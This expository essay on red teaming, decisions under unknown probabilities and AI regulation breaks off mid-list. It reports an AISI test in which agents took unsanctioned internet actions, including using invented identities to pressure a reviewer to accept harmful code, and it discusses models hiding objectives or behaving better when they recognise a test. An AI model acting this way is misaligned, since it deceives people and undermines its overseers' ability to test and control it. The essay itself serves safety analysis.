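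Security testers can show a system's owner that they got into it, which is hard to dispute. A team that challenges a plan usually has only an argument, because nobody will know whether the team was right until the disaster happens or doesn't. The team's success therefore depends much more than the testers' does on how people respond to criticism.

### Does an appointed critic help?

The simplest way to challenge a plan is to appoint a *devil's advocate*, who argues that it will fail. The Catholic Church created the post in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood.

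In a 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments, Charles Schwenk found that people who heard from a devil's advocate made better decisions, on average, than people who heard only an expert's recommendation. Coulthart's dissertation on intelligence analysis reviewed a random sample of more than 2,000 studies and found moderate to strong evidence in favour of devil's advocates. In an experiment by Roberto (2012) and two colleagues, groups trying to solve a mystery did much better if one member played devil's advocate.

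The psychologist Charlan Nemeth suspected that people respond differently to a critic who is only playing a part. She describes two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, people in groups of four considered how much compensation an injured person should receive, communicating only by computer. All of them favoured a low sum. The experimenters scripted the messages so that in some groups one member seemed to argue for a high sum. The arguments were identical whether that member appeared sincere or had apparently been asked by the experimenter to play devil's advocate.

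Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who faced a sincere critic considered both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate came up with more arguments for their original view. Appointing a devil's advocate may therefore make a team more confident in its original view.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere critic with three kinds of devil's advocate. The group knew that one advocate agreed with the assigned argument, knew that another disagreed with it, and did not know what the third believed. Participants who faced the sincere critic suggested more and better solutions to a management problem than those who faced any of the advocates. Even a critic who agreed with the argument was less useful when the experimenter had assigned the role. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with someone playing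 a part because they cannot change that person's mind.

These findings can be reconciled with Schwenk's because he compared an appointed critic with no critic, while Nemeth's experiments mainly compared an appointed critic with a sincere one. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, also found an advantage for sincere disagreement when they put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to reduce the groups' tendency to look mainly for information that supported their favoured choice. The two can also work together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, found that groups became less likely to persist with a losing investment when their members really disagreed and one of them also played devil's advocate.

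It therefore seems best to recruit somebody who already doubts the plan, and to appoint a devil's advocate only if nobody doubts it. But the experiments used short exercises, and Nemeth measured how people thought rather than whether they avoided a disaster. Working organisations have produced little evidence that is better. Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017), in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, noted that such techniques had received little systematic evaluation in that community.

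### Independence, access and a duty to answer

Sincere critics can also be wrong. In 1976 the CIA let Team B, a group of outside experts, challenge its estimates of Soviet military strength. The organisers chose people who already thought the CIA too complacent. Team B predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was less than half that. The Ministry of Defence also warns that an unscrupulous sponsor can use a red team for a "hatchet job".

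A red team should therefore be independent of both the people who wrote the plan and those who want it stopped. It also matters whom the team reports to. The ministry's own challenge office advises the Defence Secretary directly, according to Modern Civil Service's *Skills* (2023), so planners cannot easily keep its criticism of their work from the Secretary.

Critics also need access to the facts. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained an AI model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data found the aim, while the team that could only send the model requests did not. Four teams are too few to measure how much access helps, but an outsider who can only use a finished product is at a disadvantage.

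A red team's independence and access achieve little if nobody has to respond to its findings. Thiokol's engineers were sincere critics who knew the *Challenger*'s seals better than anyone, but their managers overruled them the same evening they objected to the launch. After the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, the CIA's director, William Colby, proposed a formal system for challenging analysts' conclusions. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* recounts that officials never created an office or procedure for this, although the attempt influenced the Red Cell that the CIA set up after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

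A sponsor can reduce both problems by requiring a written answer to every finding that gives either a date for the repair or a reason for refusing it. A token red-team exercise can be worse than having no critic at all because, as the ministry points out, people gain confidence in a plan that only appears to have been tested.

### How developers and governments attack AI models

AI red teaming mostly belongs to the security tradition. Testers try to get past a model's safeguards, or to make it produce harmful content or take actions its developer did not intend. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the main advantage of red teaming over a benchmark is that testers can adapt to the model. If a model refuses a dangerous request in English, a red teamer can look for a situation in which it complies.

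Leading developers use their own staff and outside specialists to test models before release, and summarise the findings in documents called *system cards*. They also use other AI models to write large numbers of test requests. These efforts find faults. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) describes a consistent pattern in which models that do very well on standard benchmarks still produce forbidden content under pressure.

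The same paper criticises red teams for stopping as soon as harmful content appears. If a model gives a tester instructions for making a poison, the developer learns that its safeguard failed, but not whether the instructions work, whether a novice could follow them, or whether they add anything to what is in a library. A planner needs those answers to estimate the harm.

Results also depend heavily on who does the testing and how. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of attempts and the tools available to the model can significantly change the outcome. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that most company staff who do this work know little about law, history or other languages and cultures, so they may overlook harms that a specialist would notice. It also reports that the field has not agreed on what red teaming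 should cover or how to judge it.

Groups of AI agents are even harder to test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that systems that behave safely in simple settings can fail in more complex ones. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated in ways that tests of a single agent would not have shown.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

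The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar surprise in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents based on seven models tried to solve a security challenge on simulated computer networks. AISI ran it 122 times. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The report's totals imply this breakdown:

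| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code accepted into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a reviewer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of harm, but concluded that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

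The result shows that such behaviour is possible, which AISI had not seen so clearly before. It would be a mistake to conclude that agents misbehave 8% of the time, because the test conditions were unusual:

- AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. The agents did not break out of the *sandbox*, the isolated environment meant to protect AISI's other systems.
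- Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet.
- In some runs, a faulty instruction led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. But agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions.
- The runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

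The table is also a poor guide to which models are safe. By the rule of three, 44 runs without an incident are consistent with an incident rate of up to about 7%, which is higher than the 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those runs were split among five models that may be very different.

AISI's security staff noticed the activity through unusual network traffic on 28 July, three days after it began. They stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, but AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it happened. It is now checking earlier tests for similar behaviour. Some of those tests may have appeared clean only because nobody detected the behaviour.

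### Why a success rate is not a failure rate

Red teams usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that produced the failure they were looking for. This is very different from how often the failure will happen in ordinary use, because the testers were trying to cause it.

Suppose a chatbot has a flaw that appears in one of every million ordinary requests. A red team works out roughly where the flaw lies, writes 500 requests aimed at it and gets 50 failures. That 10% failure rate is 100,000 times the rate in ordinary use. If customers send 100 million requests a month, they will encounter the flaw about 100 times, but nobody could have predicted that number from the red team's 10%. If someone then publishes a request that triggers the flaw, the number could rise sharply without any change to the chatbot.

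The success rate also depends on what the testers count. If an attack works on 1% of attempts, testers who make 100 independent attempts at each target will succeed at least once in 63% of cases. Two laboratories could therefore publish rates of 1% and 63% for the same model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when such rates can be treated as measurements of safety, and notes that Anthropic has described red teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can come before quantitative tests.

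### What a clean result is worth

A red team that finds a flaw has shown that the flaw exists. If it finds nothing, either there is no flaw or the team missed it. How reassuring this is depends on how likely the team was to find a flaw if there was one. Call that chance *d*, and let *q* be the probability of a serious flaw before the test. After a clean result, the probability is

P(flaw | nothing found) = q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

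Suppose the developer starts with a 30% chance that the model has a serious flaw:

| Test | Chance of finding the flaw, if it exists | Chance of a flaw after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled team with full access and several months | 90% | 4% |
| Competent team with two weeks | 50% | 18% |
| One afternoon with the finished product | 10% | 28% |

All three teams could truthfully report that they had found no serious flaw. The afternoon's work has hardly changed the estimate, but a reader who sees only the conclusion can't tell whether it came from an afternoon of work or several months.

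Hiring a second competent team would reduce the 18% to 10%, but only if the two teams do not share the same blind spots.

Nobody knows *d*, but developers can roughly estimate it by secretly planting flaws, as Marks and colleagues did with the hidden aim. If a team finds eight of ten planted flaws, its chance of finding another like them is probably around 80%. However, people can plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of, and an unforeseen kind may be much harder to find.

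Like the Shuttle's 24 safe flights, a clean result is weak evidence about rare failures. A model that fails on 1% of ordinary requests has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing a fixed test of 1,000 such requests, but a model that fails on one in a million has a 99.9% chance of passing.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) derives a general limit on how far one result can change a belief for a given amount of testing. For common harms, a clean result on a modest benchmark can be stronger evidence than a single confirmed failure. For sufficiently rare harms, no benchmark of feasible size can provide enough evidence. Kaur examined eight sets of tests and found them large enough for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare catastrophic ones.

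Skilled red teams can do better than a fixed benchmark because they search for rare failures rather than waiting for them to turn up by chance. Kaur's analysis also applies to red teaming, and shows that its value depends on how differently safe and unsafe models respond. An attack that succeeds against every model therefore doesn't help identify the dangerous one.

### When the model recognises the test

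Unlike a bridge, an AI model may behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. This recognition is called *evaluation awareness*. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The model acted covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and less often when they introduced reasoning about being tested. At least part of the good behaviour in such tests may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

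A clean result can be much weaker evidence when the model might recognise the exercise. Suppose a flawed model has a 50% chance of recognising it and behaving well throughout. The chance that the skilled team in the table finds the flaw then falls from 90% to 45%, and the chance of a flaw after a clean result rises from 4% to 19%. The effect is worst for a model that is deliberately hiding something, because it has the most reason to look for signs of a test.

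Recognising a test could also make a model behave worse, because an agent that thinks the people it is deceiving are invented may do things it would refuse to do to real people. AISI could not establish how far the agents in its July test believed they were in a fictional scenario.

Researchers look for evaluation awareness partly by counting how often a model mentions being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the model's developer, compares this rate in safety tests with the rate in ordinary use. The two rates were similar except in a test of attempts to get past the model's safeguards. The developer warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so a low rate is only weak reassurance.

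Making tests more realistic seems more promising. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) tested this with GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. Conventional safety tests produced far more signs of test awareness than ordinary use. In tests that simulated ordinary use, all three measures of awareness were within 2.6 times their real-world rates. But the detector was also GPT-5.2, so it could have missed the same signs in both settings.

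Simulating ordinary use is least helpful for catastrophic failures, which may depend on situations that ordinary users never create. AISI notes in its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform. A model given control of a power grid could therefore reasonably suspect a test, even if the simulated control room looked realistic. After its July incident, AISI concluded that containment should not depend on a model choosing to stay within its limits.

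## How should a regulator decide when the probability is unknown?

A regulator that pays for risk models, forecasts and red teams may still not know the probability of a disaster to within a factor of a thousand. American agencies have had to compare the costs and benefits of major rules since 1981, but Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) calls unknown probabilities a major blind spot of the method.

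Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and fully prevents a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. Experts agree only that the chance of the disaster is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10,000 per year. The expected loss is therefore between $100,000 and $100 million a year. The safeguard is worth buying if the chance exceeds the *break-even probability*, which is its cost divided by the loss:

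$10 million / $1 trillion = 1 in 100,000

The experts' range extends from a hundredth of this figure to ten times it.

### One safeguard under several rules

A regulator who follows *expected value* picks the option with the lowest average cost, and needs a single probability to calculate that average. The regulator can get one from the *principle of insufficient reason*, which treats all possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any. If every probability in the range is equally likely, the average is about 1 in 20,000, the expected loss is $50 million, and the regulator should buy.

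But the regulator could just as well treat each tenfold step in the range as equally likely. The average probability is then about 1 in 69,000 and the expected loss is $14 million. A regulator who takes the middle of that tenfold scale, about 1 in 316,000, gets an expected loss of $3 million and should refuse. All three methods look neutral. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) calls the principle essentially arbitrary.

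*Maximin* ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is a loss of $1 trillion without the safeguard and $10 million with it, so the regulator buys the safeguard. A milder version compares the worst *expected* losses, which are $100 million without the safeguard and $10 million with it.

Under *minimax regret*, the regulator picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the extra cost compared with the best choice in hindsight. Buying wastes at most $9.9 million, which happens if the probability is at the bottom of the range, while refusing costs up to $90 million more than buying if the probability is at the top. The regulator therefore buys.

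Most of these rules favour buying at $10 million, but they differ enormously in how much they would allow the regulator to spend:

| Rule | What it assumes | Highest acceptable price per year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, middle of the tenfold scale | The midpoint is a fair guess | $3 million |
| Expected value, tenfold steps equally likely | Each tenfold step deserves equal weight | $14 million |
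| Expected value, probabilities equally likely | Each probability deserves equal weight | $50 million |
| Minimax regret | Only the two ends of the range matter | $50 million |
| Maximin on expected losses | The highest probability is correct | $100 million |
| Maximin on outcomes | The disaster will happen | $1 trillion |

The ends of the range are a matter of judgement. If one more expert's estimate raised the top to 1 in 1,000, the highest price under minimax regret would rise from $50 million to $500 million.

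Sunstein recommends comparing the whole range with the break-even point. A cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion is worth having because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. The $10 million safeguard is harder to judge because the break-even point falls inside the range. But the experts' task is now easier, since they only need to say whether the chance is above or below 1 in 100,000.

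The regulator could also wait for better data. White House guidance in force until 2023 told agencies to consider this, but warned that delay has costs. In the example, a year without the safeguard saves $10 million but adds an expected loss of between $100,000 and $100 million, so whether waiting is worthwhile also depends on the unknown probability.

### When does it make sense to plan for the worst?

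The philosopher John Rawls defended maximin only for unusual situations in which the chooser cannot put reliable probabilities on the outcomes, cares little about gaining more than the safe option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the alternatives. Sunstein illustrates this with an example from another philosopher, Stephen Gardiner. One option leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds would sensibly give up the chance of an extra $50. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic.

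The $10 million safeguard fits Rawls's conditions for using the maximin rule fairly well, because a rich country would hardly notice the money. A ban on a technology worth $900 billion a year does not fit them, because people would care a great deal about losing those benefits. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the rule a terrible idea in general because it is likely to leave people worse off.

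Advanced AI may be a case where both the possible harm and the possible benefit are enormous and nobody can assign probabilities to either. Break-even analysis doesn't help in such a case, and Sunstein offers no replacement. His 2024 essay ends with what he calls a "mildly desperate" request for help from decision theorists.

### Safety goals and reasonable practicability

Regulators often decide how much risk is acceptable before they consider particular safeguards. In 1986, for example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted the goals that nuclear plants should add no significant risk to anyone's life or health, and should be no more dangerous to society than competing ways of generating electricity.

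Siu and colleagues give the numerical version. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents Americans face. The same percentage applies to cancer deaths. About 5 Americans in 10,000 died in accidents each year at the time, so the limit for prompt death was about 1 in 2 million per year.

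The risks of cancer and prompt death from a reactor accident are hard to calculate, so the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses simpler measures. It uses core damage frequency in place of the cancer risk. For prompt deaths, it uses the frequency of large releases of radioactive material that happen before people nearby can evacuate.

A numerical goal makes decisions more consistent, but the regulator still needs a probability to compare with it. The NRC's goals also cover only some of the harm. An accident could make a city uninhabitable and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, yet cause no prompt deaths if everyone left in time.

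In Britain, operators also have to reduce risks until they are *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). The test comes from a 1949 court case over a miner killed when a roadway collapsed. The court held that an employer could omit a precaution only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk. British officials later suggested at the Sizewell B reactor inquiry that a precaution against a high risk to the public could cost up to ten times its benefit before it became disproportionate.

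With that factor of ten, the operator in the example must buy the safeguard if it prevents an expected loss of at least $1 million a year, so the break-even probability falls from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000,000. That is still inside the experts' range, but ALARP also requires the operator to show that the safeguard isn't worth its cost before rejecting it.

### Protection against failures nobody has listed

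*Defence in depth* means putting several different barriers between a fault and a disaster, so that safety does not depend on any one of them. A reactor's designers try to prevent faults, add systems that correct them, provide emergency cooling in case those systems fail, and put a containment building around the reactor. Local officials plan an evacuation in case the containment fails too.

The later barriers can help even if nobody foresaw the accident. Suppose the accidents on an analyst's list have a combined chance of one in a million per year, and the ones nobody has thought of have a combined chance of one in 100,000. A new valve that prevents every listed accident would reduce the total risk by only 9%. A containment building that holds nine times out of ten, whatever melted the core, would reduce it by 90%. But the analyst can calculate only the listed risk, and so would conclude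 that the valve is better because it removes 100% of the risk rather than 90%.

At Three Mile Island, the containment held, although the Reactor Safety Study had not described that accident. At Fukushima, the tsunami flooded backup generators and electrical panels together, a common-cause failure. An extra barrier therefore helps most if it works differently from the others and is in a different place.

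Defence in depth doesn't tell a regulator when to stop adding barriers. Since 1995 the NRC's policy has been to use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to remove unnecessary requirements as well as to support new ones. For example, radiation gradually makes reactor vessels brittle, but PRAs showed that the vessels were much less likely to crack than engineers had thought. The NRC then gave plants the option of a less restrictive rule. But a barrier that looks redundant in a PRA may be the one that would stop an accident the PRA left out, so the NRC has good reason not to rely on the calculated risk alone.

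### Plans that do tolerably well in many futures

*Robust decision making*, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, starts from a plan instead of a probability. Analysts test the plan in hundreds or thousands of simulated futures and look for conditions shared by the futures where it fails. They then change the plan and test it again. They want a plan that does tolerably well in most futures, even if it is the best in few of them.

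In the example, the regulator might look for a cheaper safeguard and find one that costs $2 million a year and prevents 90% of the loss. The table gives the total annual cost of each plan, in millions of dollars, including the expected loss that remains:

| Chance of disaster per year | No safeguard | $2 million safeguard | $10 million safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 2.0 | 10 |
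| 1 in a million | 1 | 2.1 | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 12 | 10 |

The cheaper safeguard is the best choice in only one row, but it costs at most $2 million more than the best choice in any row. Doing nothing can cost $90 million more than the best choice, and the full safeguard can cost almost $10 million more.

RAND researchers used the method to test a water agency's long-term plan in Southern California. The plan did badly mainly in futures where the region became drier, less rain reached the groundwater, and climate change reduced the supply of imported water. The agency could watch for those conditions without first agreeing on how likely they were.

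The results still depend on which futures the analysts simulate. As with the AI crisis games, a plan that works in 90% of the simulations does not necessarily have a 90% chance of working. Whether a plan works "tolerably well" is also a value judgement. Many people would accept a plan that left 10% of a financial loss, but not one that left 10% of the original chance of human extinction.

### When the possible loss has no ceiling

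The loss in the example cannot exceed $1 trillion. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) examined what happens to cost-benefit analysis when the possible loss has no such limit.

The economist Weitzman pointed out that a limited record can show a lot about ordinary outcomes but little about extreme ones. A forecaster who admits this has to use a probability distribution with a heavy tail. People also suffer more from each further loss as they become poorer. As the imagined disaster gets worse, its probability therefore falls more slowly than the harm grows, so the expected harm increases without limit. Weitzman called this result the *dismal theorem*.

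William Nordhaus, another economist, simplified the mathematics. Let *c* be what people can still consume after a disaster, as a share of the normal amount. An extra dollar is then worth c^(−α), where α measures how strongly people dislike risk. If the probability density of very low values of c is proportional to c^k, the expected value of an extra dollar depends on adding up

c^k × c^(−α) = c^(k − α)

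for all values of c down to zero. The total is finite only if α is less than k + 1. The theorem therefore requires a very heavy tail (a small k), a very strong dislike of risk (a large α), or some of both.

Weitzman avoided an infinite answer by setting a value, λ, on the survival of civilisation, measured in multiples of a person's consumption. With α at 2, the share *w* of consumption that a society should give up to remove a probability *q* of a life-ending catastrophe is given by

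1 / (1 − w) = 1 + qλ

For a 0.5% chance of catastrophe and a λ of 1,000, the society should give up 83% of its consumption. If λ is 100, roughly the value economists use for an individual life, it should give up 33%. A cost-benefit analysis of such a catastrophe can therefore depend mostly on λ, which nobody can measure for a civilisation.

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that Weitzman's dismal theorem holds only under limited conditions. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, gave the example of an asteroid that humanity could deflect for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's assumptions, people should pay this even if the chance of impact were far smaller than one in a trillion trillion. Nordhaus thought it more realistic to treat the end of all consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad.

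He also looked for heavy tails in the economic records of 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output per person fell by at least 15% in 11% of the ten-year periods, and by more than half in about 1%. He concluded that with a tail exponent of 3, α would have to be at least 4 for the theorem to apply, a value higher than economists normally observe.

That margin looks too wide, because Nordhaus's estimates describe the chance of consumption falling below c, and the exponent for that is one higher than the k in his formula. With an exponent of 3, the theorem would therefore apply once α reached 3. For declines of more than 70%, the estimated exponent is only about 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75. Weitzman considers 2 a plausible value for α, so the data still support Nordhaus, but not by much. Past recessions and wars may also be a poor guide to a disaster that ends civilisation.

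Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, had already replied that Nordhaus's own results depend on the formula he chose for the damage from extreme warming. In that formula, a richer economy makes up for a hotter climate fairly easily. Under another simple formula, in which this is harder, the recommended emissions cuts are much deeper, even without any uncertainty.

Nordhaus seems right that the theorem doesn't justify unlimited spending on every imaginable catastrophe, and Weitzman seems right that an arbitrary ceiling on the loss can determine the result. A regulator can check for this problem with a test Nordhaus suggests. Suppose a building code bans construction within 100 metres of a fault, based on earthquakes expected once in 100 years. The regulator then recalculates the distance to include earthquakes expected once in 1,000 years, once in 10,000 years and so on.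 If the distance hardly changes, the rarer earthquakes don't matter much. If it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, the code depends on an arbitrary cut-off for which earthquakes to include.

Nordhaus also noted that the theorem does not include policies. If no available measure could stop the largest asteroids, the risk from them should not affect the choice between measures, however terrible an impact would be.

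### Precautions can do harm too

The strong form of the *precautionary principle* places the burden of proof on whoever creates a possible danger, and requires regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that this is "literally paralyzing" because regulating and doing nothing both create risks, and the principle therefore forbids both.

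Germany's response to Fukushima shows how large the risks of a precaution can be. Germany closed eight reactors in 2011 and the last ones in 2023. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the closures were costing about $12 billion a year, mostly because pollution from the coal plants that replaced much of the electricity killed about 1,100 more people annually. If a meltdown would cost $1 trillion, closing the reactors was worthwhile only if their combined chance of having one was more than 1.2% a year.

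Precautions can also turn out to be unnecessary. In 1976 a soldier in New Jersey died of an influenza virus that experts thought resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. The American government vaccinated about 45 million people, but no pandemic came. For every 100,000 people who received it, the vaccine caused about one case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis.

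A false alarm doesn't prove that a precaution was a mistake. If the chance of disaster in the safeguard example is 1 in 100,000 a year, the safeguard is fair value, even though it will be unnecessary in 99,999 years out of 100,000. In a government review of the 1976 programme, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg made the more useful criticism that officials should have separated the decision to make the vaccine from the decision to use it. Stockpiling the vaccine would have avoided the side effects, but vaccination might have started too late if a pandemic had come.

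Lost benefits are harder to see than side effects, because nobody can point to the patients whom a banned drug would have cured, but they can completely change the decision. Suppose the regulator could prevent the $1 trillion disaster only by banning a technology worth $50 billion a year. The break-even probability would then be 5% a year, 500 times the top of the experts' range. The evidence that makes a $10 million safeguard look sensible would fall far short of justifying the ban.

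Sunstein discusses a narrower rule under which regulators would take elaborate steps against potentially catastrophic harms whose probability is unknown. He sees serious problems with it when the precaution is very costly, sacrifices large benefits or creates uncertain risks of its own. With those limits, the rule is reasonable for cheap safeguards but gives little guidance on expensive ones.

### Does a big enough disaster always deserve attention?

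*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Hospital emergency departments already apply this principle when they examine many people who turn out to be healthy, because missing a heart attack is much worse than doing an unnecessary test. Criminal courts do the opposite and let some guilty people go free, because they consider convicting the innocent worse.

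The philosopher Price argues that people who dismiss the possibility of an AI doomsday need a much stronger case than people who want to investigate it, because everyone could die if it is wrongly dismissed. He does not claim that a doomsday is likely. He was responding to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and concentrate on present harms.

The safeguard example supports his view on investigation. If each tenfold step in the probability range is equally likely, there is a two-thirds chance that the safeguard isn't worth its price. A study that revealed the true probability would therefore save the regulator about $5 million a year on average. But when a disaster has no precedent, there may be no study that can reveal its probability, and a study that leaves the range unchanged wouldn't help with this decision.

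Price also proposes commercial aviation as a very rough benchmark. Airlines have about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and he suggests that the acceptable risk from a species-threatening AI should be no higher. However, it is unclear what would count as one flight, and a limit of one in 10 million per model release is very different from one in 10 million per conversation.

The main worry about the argument is that a large enough imaginary disaster could justify almost anything. Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*, after a story in which a stranger asks for money and promises an enormous reward. However little the victim believes the promise, the stranger can increase the reward to compensate. Similarly, if someone claims that a trillion trillion future lives are at stake, even a one in a billion billion chance that they are right makes the expected loss a million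 lives.

Price replies that regulators will have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern, and that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is a fair answer for AI, where the median forecasts in the 2022 tournament were 0.38% and 3%. But it doesn't solve the general problem, and opinions about an unprecedented event are weak evidence that its probability is large.

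A regulator could ignore every probability below some cut-off, such as one in a million. Weitzman criticises such cut-offs as arbitrary, and the result also depends on how an analyst describes the danger. A disaster with a 1 in 1,000 chance would be ignored if the analyst split it into a million separate routes, each with a one in a billion chance. Applying the cut-off to the total probability is safer than applying it to each route.

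A regulator can also ask what supports the probability. A one-in-a-million chance based on a long record of similar machines deserves more weight than the same figure invented for a story. When the danger is invented, the precaution may seem just as likely to cause the catastrophe. But regulators should be equally sceptical of a tiny probability offered as reassurance, because the argument behind it may be wrong.

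Courts would have to decide without a known probability if someone sued to stop a dangerous experiment. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, suggests that they should reason qualitatively instead of relying on a calculated probability. His main example is the Large Hadron Collider. About half the world's particle physicists did research at CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, so independent experts were hard to find. All five members of its safety group worked in CERN's theory division.

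The safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider kept changing. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the Large Hadron Collider might make them. A 2003 CERN report relied on black holes evaporating, but a leading theorist questioned in 2004 whether they would. Giddings and Mangano published their layered argument in 2008. A CERN physicist later called the safety reviews a "foregone conclusion".

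Johnson accepts that none of this means the collider is dangerous. Scientists who replace an argument after criticism may be doing what they should. A judge would need to know whether the latest argument had also faced determined critics, and whether CERN would have delayed the experiment if those critics had found a serious flaw.

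## What do AI laws and company policies require planners to prepare for?

The main AI laws, in the European Union and three American states, require AI developers to write plans for managing catastrophic risks, follow them and report serious incidents. These laws set no limit on the probability of a catastrophe, whereas aviation and nuclear regulators do.

In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A code of practice sets out a voluntary way to comply, according to a statement by the experts who chaired its drafting, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. The American laws are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

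| | EU Act and code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Code published July 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Harm covered | Significant effects on health, safety, rights or society, with no figure | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same as California | Same as California |
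| Analysis | Scenarios, a risk model, and estimates of probability and severity | Whatever the developer's own framework sets out | Same as California | The developer's own framework |
| Who checks | The EU's AI Office and, usually, outside evaluators | Nobody routinely | A new state office | An independent auditor every year |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 |
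| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### What counts as a catastrophe

*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute materially to the harm in the table. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

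This definition omits some large harms. If criminals used an AI model to attack 1,000 hospitals separately and each attack caused $5 million in damage, the total would be $5 billion, but no single incident would come near the threshold. The word "foreseeable" may matter more. Courts will have to interpret it, but a developer could argue that a failure nobody had imagined was not foreseeable. If courts agreed, the duty would be weakest under deep ambiguity, where planners most need help. "Material" also has no numerical threshold, so it is unclear whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster would qualify.

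The European definition is broader but vaguer. It covers risks that are specific to the most capable models and could spread widely and do significant harm. The EU's Code of Practice requires every developer who signs it to assess four such risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of large groups or powerful people. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), the code applies to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The threshold in the American laws is ten times as high, and most of their duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

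### What the European code asks for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes most of the methods that reactor engineers and AI researchers use. Before releasing a model, a developer must:

1. List the risks the model could create. To help, the code supplies 14 abilities, 10 tendencies and 13 circumstances that could contribute, such as colluding with other AI systems.
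2. Write scenarios in which each risk leads to harm.
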